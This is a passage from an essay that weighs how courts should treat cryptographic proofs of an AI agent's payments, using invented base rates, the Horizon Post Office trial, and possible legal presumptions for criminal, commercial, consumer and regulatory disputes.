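Suppose the clerk never gets the change history, or it turns out to be inconclusive. The court then has a valid proof and at least two explanations for the missing £9,600. The firm will probably argue that its system rarely goes wrong, which may be true, but clerks rarely steal either. The court already knows that something rare has happened, so it has to compare how likely each rare cause is.

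### Two rare causes

Let *f* be the rate at which system faults cause losses like this one, and *h* the rate at which dishonest clerks cause them. If no evidence distinguishes the two kinds of loss, the chance that a system fault caused this one is *f*/(*f* + *h*). Ladkin and colleagues suggested the same comparison for ordinary software. A proof lowers this chance by removing some of the faults counted in *f*.

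Suppose that in every million payments, five go astray through execution faults, in which the software breaks its own specification. Another five go astray through specification and input faults, such as a missing check on the bank account or false details planted by an outsider. Clerks steal five more. Without a proof, the chance that the system is to blame for a stray payment is 10/15, or 67%. A perfect proof of execution rules out the first kind of fault and lowers that chance to 5/10, or 50%.

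| Thefts by clerks per million payments | Chance that the system is to blame, without a proof | The same chance, with a perfect proof of execution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/11 = 91% | 5/6 = 83% |
| 5 | 10/15 = 67% | 5/10 = 50% |
| 50 | 10/60 = 17% | 5/55 = 9% |

In all three rows, the system handles 99.999% of payments without a fault, even before anyone adds a proof, so a court can't use that figure to decide whom to blame.

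The proof does count against the clerk. In the middle row it doubles the odds that she is guilty, from 1:2 to 1:1, because every theft by a clerk comes with a valid proof but only half of the system's faults do. If execution faults made up 95 of every 100 system faults, the proof would multiply the odds by 20. Its weight therefore depends on the share of system faults it rules out, and nobody can calculate that share from the soundness error.

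At 50%, the firm has not shown that its case is more likely than not, so the burden of proof decides the claim. Hicks warns that when a bug and a fraud are about equally probable, "we are left with biases". A judge might find it easier to believe the computer than the clerk.

The rates are only a starting point, and one good piece of evidence about this payment can easily matter more than the proof. An entry in the sign-in log that is ten times as likely if she is guilty as if she is innocent would raise the chance of her guilt from 50% to 91%. An entry ten times as likely if she is innocent would lower it to 9%.

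### The argument from 50,000 bugs

At the Horizon trial in 2019, the Post Office's computer expert, Robert Worden, tried to settle the question from reliability alone. The High Court (2019) judgment reproduces his reasoning. He began with an average of 13,560 branches over 19 years, or about 3 million monthly branch accounts. The claimants' branches handled only 37% as many transactions as the average branch, so he expected bugs to affect them less often and raised the 3 million to 8 million.

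He then imagined a bug that had occurred 16 times and cost £1,000 each time. The chance that it had affected a particular claimant's branch in a particular month was 16 in 8 million, or two in a million. Horizon would have needed 50,000 such bugs to raise the chance of such a loss to one in ten, and the experts had found only a handful. Worden concluded that the claimants could not credibly blame Horizon for their shortfalls. He estimated that bugs could explain no more than 0.4% of their claimed losses.

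Worden's multiplication is right, but the result is the wrong probability. It is the chance that a bug would strike a branch picked at random, before anyone knows the branch has a shortfall. The calculation has an *f* but no *h*, because Worden did not compare that chance with how often theft or carelessness would produce the same shortfall. Jeremy Dawson, in Post Office Scandal's *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*, compares this to arguing that a murder defendant is almost certainly innocent because Britain has only one homicide a year for every 100,000 people.

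Mr Justice Fraser held that the analysis had no evidential value. The claimants had joined the case because they believed that Horizon had harmed them, so they were not a random sample of sub-postmasters. The bugs did not affect branches at random either. The Dalmellington bug seems to have affected only branches that served a smaller outreach branch, and another bug affected only foreign currency transactions. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, thought the Dalmellington bug had affected one branch five times. When the Post Office's barrister compared bugs to lightning, Coyne replied that it would be very unusual for lightning to hit one person that often.

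Fraser also found the reasoning circular. Worden relied on Horizon's good record in service, which the trial was supposed to examine, and he assumed that every bug was already known. After the trial ended, the Post Office disclosed about 5,000 more entries from the Known Error Log, according to the copy of the judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry.

Fraser tested the method on a known fault, the Dalmellington bug. By that method, the bug was overwhelmingly unlikely to have affected any branch's accounts between 2010 and 2015, but it had. He thought the whole exercise amounted to saying that Horizon was "mostly right, most of the time". The claims were tiny compared with the business that passed through Horizon, so the system could have been right nearly all the time and still have caused them.

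Fraser wanted a court considering a single disputed account to look at what the branch did in that period, weigh the evidence for and against a bug along with any evidence of other causes, and then apply the burden of proof. He said he would not have allowed either side to call a statistician.

Worden's mistake can be corrected by putting *h* back. But Steven Murdoch, who had helped to expose the flaw in chip cards, pointed out in *Resolving disputes through computer evidence* (Bentham's Gaze, 2019) that the corrected argument is circular and adds little. To use the formula, someone at the trial would have needed to know how often Horizon caused shortfalls, which was what the parties were disputing.

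Counting causes from the available records would have made *f* too low and *h* too high. According to the High Court, Fujitsu regularly recorded user error as a "catch all" unless someone ruled it out to Fujitsu's satisfaction. Worden also expected money lost through small bugs to turn up somewhere else. He had not noticed that the Post Office kept unexplained surpluses in a suspense account and could credit them to its own profits after three years.

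The formula is therefore more useful for exposing a bad argument than for giving a jury a number. If an expert testifies in the clerk's case that only five certified payments in a million go wrong, her lawyer should ask how many clerks in a million steal.

### When every certificate has the same fault

Some faults are separate accidents, such as a memory error in one machine. Others are in the specification or the software and affect every certificate made with it. The firm's missing check on the bank account is a fault of the second kind, so it was there before the payment to supplier 42 and will still be there for the next payment.

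The difference matters a lot when many cases depend on similar proofs. Suppose ten clerks at ten firms are each accused on the strength of a valid proof. If each proof had an independent 1% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be one in 10²⁰. But if all ten firms had bought the same specification, and there was a 1% chance that it left out something vital, the chance that all ten were misleading would be 1%, so the tenth valid proof would add almost no reassurance to the first.

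Shared faults also attract thieves. If one gang discovers that the specification leaves out bank accounts, others will copy the gang, and specification and input faults might rise from 5 per million payments to 50. If thefts by clerks stayed at 5, the chance that the system is to blame for a certified loss would rise from 50% to 91%, but the certificates would look the same.

Courts can make this worse if they treat earlier verdicts as evidence that a system works, as the Post Office did when it cited its convictions in support of Horizon. If ten clerks are convicted on the basis of the same specification, their convictions amount to at most one test of it. But one careful review of that specification could help all ten clerks.

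### The case for a presumption

The best argument for giving certificates special legal weight is that each one concerns the action in dispute. The English presumption about computers rests on the general belief that they work, and Worden started from an average over millions of accounts. A certificate is about one £9,600 payment, which is much closer to the kind of evidence Fraser asked for.

Gabbay argues on technical grounds that people should trust an agent's action because it carries "cryptographically checkable evidence of correctness", where correctness means that the action satisfies its specification. A legal presumption based on a proof that anyone can check would have a better foundation than the one English courts already apply to every computer, though Gabbay does not propose a rule of evidence.

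Checking a proof is also quick. An expert could verify a simple policy proof on a laptop in a fraction of a second, whereas section 69 took up many hours of the trial at Isleworth. If courts could take the result as settled, they would have more time for the supplier record.

The third argument is that legal credit rewards firms for certifying. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on liability for AI, similarly argues that a developer gains a strong but not decisive presumption that it acted reasonably if it can document that it followed recognised standards, such as the US government's framework for managing AI risks. Without some reward, a firm might decide that certificates only create records for its opponents to use. The clerk could be worse off if the agent left no reliable record.

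These arguments support a presumption less than they seem to. If a proof takes a fraction of a second to check, the firm can easily show that it is valid and hardly needs a presumption. A presumption saves much effort only on facts that are hard to prove, such as whether the specification was adequate and the supplier record was true, and the proof provides no evidence about those facts.

A presumption can also discourage care, as can a safe harbour whose standard omits something important. Hicks observes that an operator has a perverse incentive not to spend money on reliability when it can pass the cost of faults on to the people those faults harm. Even without a presumption, careful firms get some credit if courts weigh certificates like any other evidence.

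### Four rules for the clerk's case

This comparison is original analysis based on the invented rates, not a statement of current law. Suppose the firm sues the clerk for the £9,600, both sides accept that either she or a system fault caused the loss, and the only evidence is a valid, perfect proof of execution. Under the first and last rules, the presumption puts the legal burden on the other side.

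| Rule | What the firm must prove | The chance of a system fault that the court in effect starts from | Who loses without further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume the action correct | That the proof is valid | 0% | The clerk |
| Presume only the exact statement proved | That the proof is valid, and that the clerk caused the loss | 50% | The firm |
| Presume nothing, and require proof that the whole chain is sound | That the specification, data, software and keys were sound, and that the clerk caused the loss | 67%, if the firm can't prove this and the court ignores the certificate | The firm |
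| Presume against the deployer when harm occurs | That its system was not at fault | 100% | The firm |

**Presuming the action correct** goes far beyond the evidence. The proof lowers the chance of a system fault from 67% to 50%, but the presumption treats it as zero. The clerk could also object that the payment was plainly not correct, since everyone knows that a fraudster has the money. The firm would then have to ask the court to presume instead that the agent was not at fault, and the proof does not establish that either.

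A lighter version would put only an evidential burden on her. She could meet that burden by showing that the specification includes no check of the bank account, provided the firm had let her read the specification.

**Presuming only the exact statement proved** disadvantages the clerk very little. The court would accept that the data used in the proof met the three conditions. If a published commitment ties the certificate to the firm's records, the court would also accept that the data came from those records. The clerk could still rebut the presumption by showing that a known fault affects that version of the software, and the firm would then have to produce the list and the order.

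This rule works only if the court keeps the statement narrow. A judge could tell the jury in ordinary words what the proof establishes, and add that it does not show who owns the bank account or who last changed it.

**Presuming nothing** gives the clerk the same result in this example and is much more burdensome, though it sounds safer for her. It would also bring back the problems of section 69, because a strict court might never admit a certificate and a lenient one might accept a manager's unsupported assurance.

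American rule-makers have considered a more practical test. In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), a draft note to Rule 707 would have judges regulate machine-generated output before trial "in essentially the same way as expert testimony". This would require much less than proof of a perfect chain, but it would let the clerk's lawyer ask what the method measures.

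**Presuming against the deployer** has some support in a narrower form. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, argues that missing, selective or self-serving logs are evidence of defective design. Under its approach, a court could assume that missing records would have hurt the party responsible for them (an adverse inference), or shift the burden to whoever controlled the logging. The paper also considers whether an agent's safeguards take effect at legally important moments, such as a large financial commitment. The firm's agent could have waited for a person's approval before its first payment to a changed account.

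Fraser was more cautious about penalising a party for its handling of documents. He severely criticised the Post Office's disclosure but, according to the High Court, told both sides that this gave nobody a "head start" on the main issues. That approach is reasonable when the documents eventually arrive, as many did in that case. It is less helpful to the clerk if the firm has permanently deleted the change history.

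A presumption that arises from the harm alone would go too far in her case. At the invented rates, clerks are responsible for half of the certified losses, and a guilty clerk could keep the money unless her employer proved that its own system had no fault. For this claim, it is probably fairest to presume that the exact statement proved is true, and to draw an adverse inference if the firm has lost or withheld records it should have kept.

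### The same proof in other settings

The right rule also depends on who chose the specification, who can absorb the loss and how bad a mistake would be. These conclusions, too, are arguments rather than statements of existing law, except where a source is named.

In a criminal trial, a court should presume no more than the exact statement that was proved, and only after the prosecution has disclosed the specification and the change history. The clerk should carry at most an evidential burden, as she does under the existing presumption about computers. The threshold for challenging that presumption is low in principle, according to Counsel's *the presumption that computers are reliable*.

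Even favourable rates would not justify a conviction on the proof alone. If clerks stole 50 times in every million payments and the proof was perfect, the system would still have caused one certified loss in eleven, and a court that convicted every accused clerk would convict one innocent person for every ten guilty. A presumption against the deployer would add little here, because the deployer is not on trial and the prosecution must already prove the clerk's guilt.

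In a **dispute between firms**, averages become useful. Suppose a firm and the company that sold it an AI agent both expect five faulty payments in every million certified ones, each costing £9,600. The expected loss is £48,000, or about 5p a payment, and they can agree in advance who will bear it or buy insurance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes records that identify the legal person responsible for each action and help insurers price the risk. It would also let the parties divide the loss by contract and, if they wish, fix the amount.

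Two firms could therefore reasonably agree to treat certified payments as correct between themselves, if both had read the specification and the price reflected the risk. The agreement would be much less fair to a small firm that had to accept the seller's standard terms. It should never be used to decide whether an employee is a thief, because she can't insure herself against a wrongful conviction.

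In a consumer claim, the business chose the specification and holds the records. Stephen Mason represented Alain Job for free in his claim against the Halifax over disputed cash withdrawals. In *Evidence from computers*, published in Barrister Magazine, Mason recalls knowing that the bank would argue that its systems were presumed reliable. He had only a page and a half of his own research to answer with. A customer without a lawyer would usually have even less.

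*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, notes that the presumption matters in payment disputes as well as in the Horizon cases. In 2020 Marshall expected that banks might have to produce evidence in future litigation that their systems are reliable. Certificates could be part of that evidence, but a bank should not be able to rely on them alone.

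A presumption against the deployer makes most sense in this setting. If a bank's agent sends £600 of a customer's money to a stranger, and the customer credibly explains why she did not approve it, the bank should have to show what happened. Some dishonest customers would win, but the bank can spread those losses over millions of payments and rebut false claims with other evidence, such as a message in which the customer asked for the payment.

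In **routine supervision**, a regulator can safely presume that the exact statement proved is true, because it is deciding where to look, not whom to punish. Certificates would let it automatically check every payment against the £10,000 limit, so it could concentrate on what the specification leaves out.

A regulator would be unlikely to find rare frauds through random checks. If five payments in a million have gone to fraudsters despite valid proofs, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 0.5% chance of including any of them. But if all five were among the 1,000 payments that followed a recent change of bank details, the regulator would find them all by checking that group. It could also review a specification once on behalf of all the firms that use it.

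If the regulator then wanted to fine a firm, it would be deciding more than where to look. The firm could offer its certificates in its defence, and they should carry the same limited weight as they would against the clerk.
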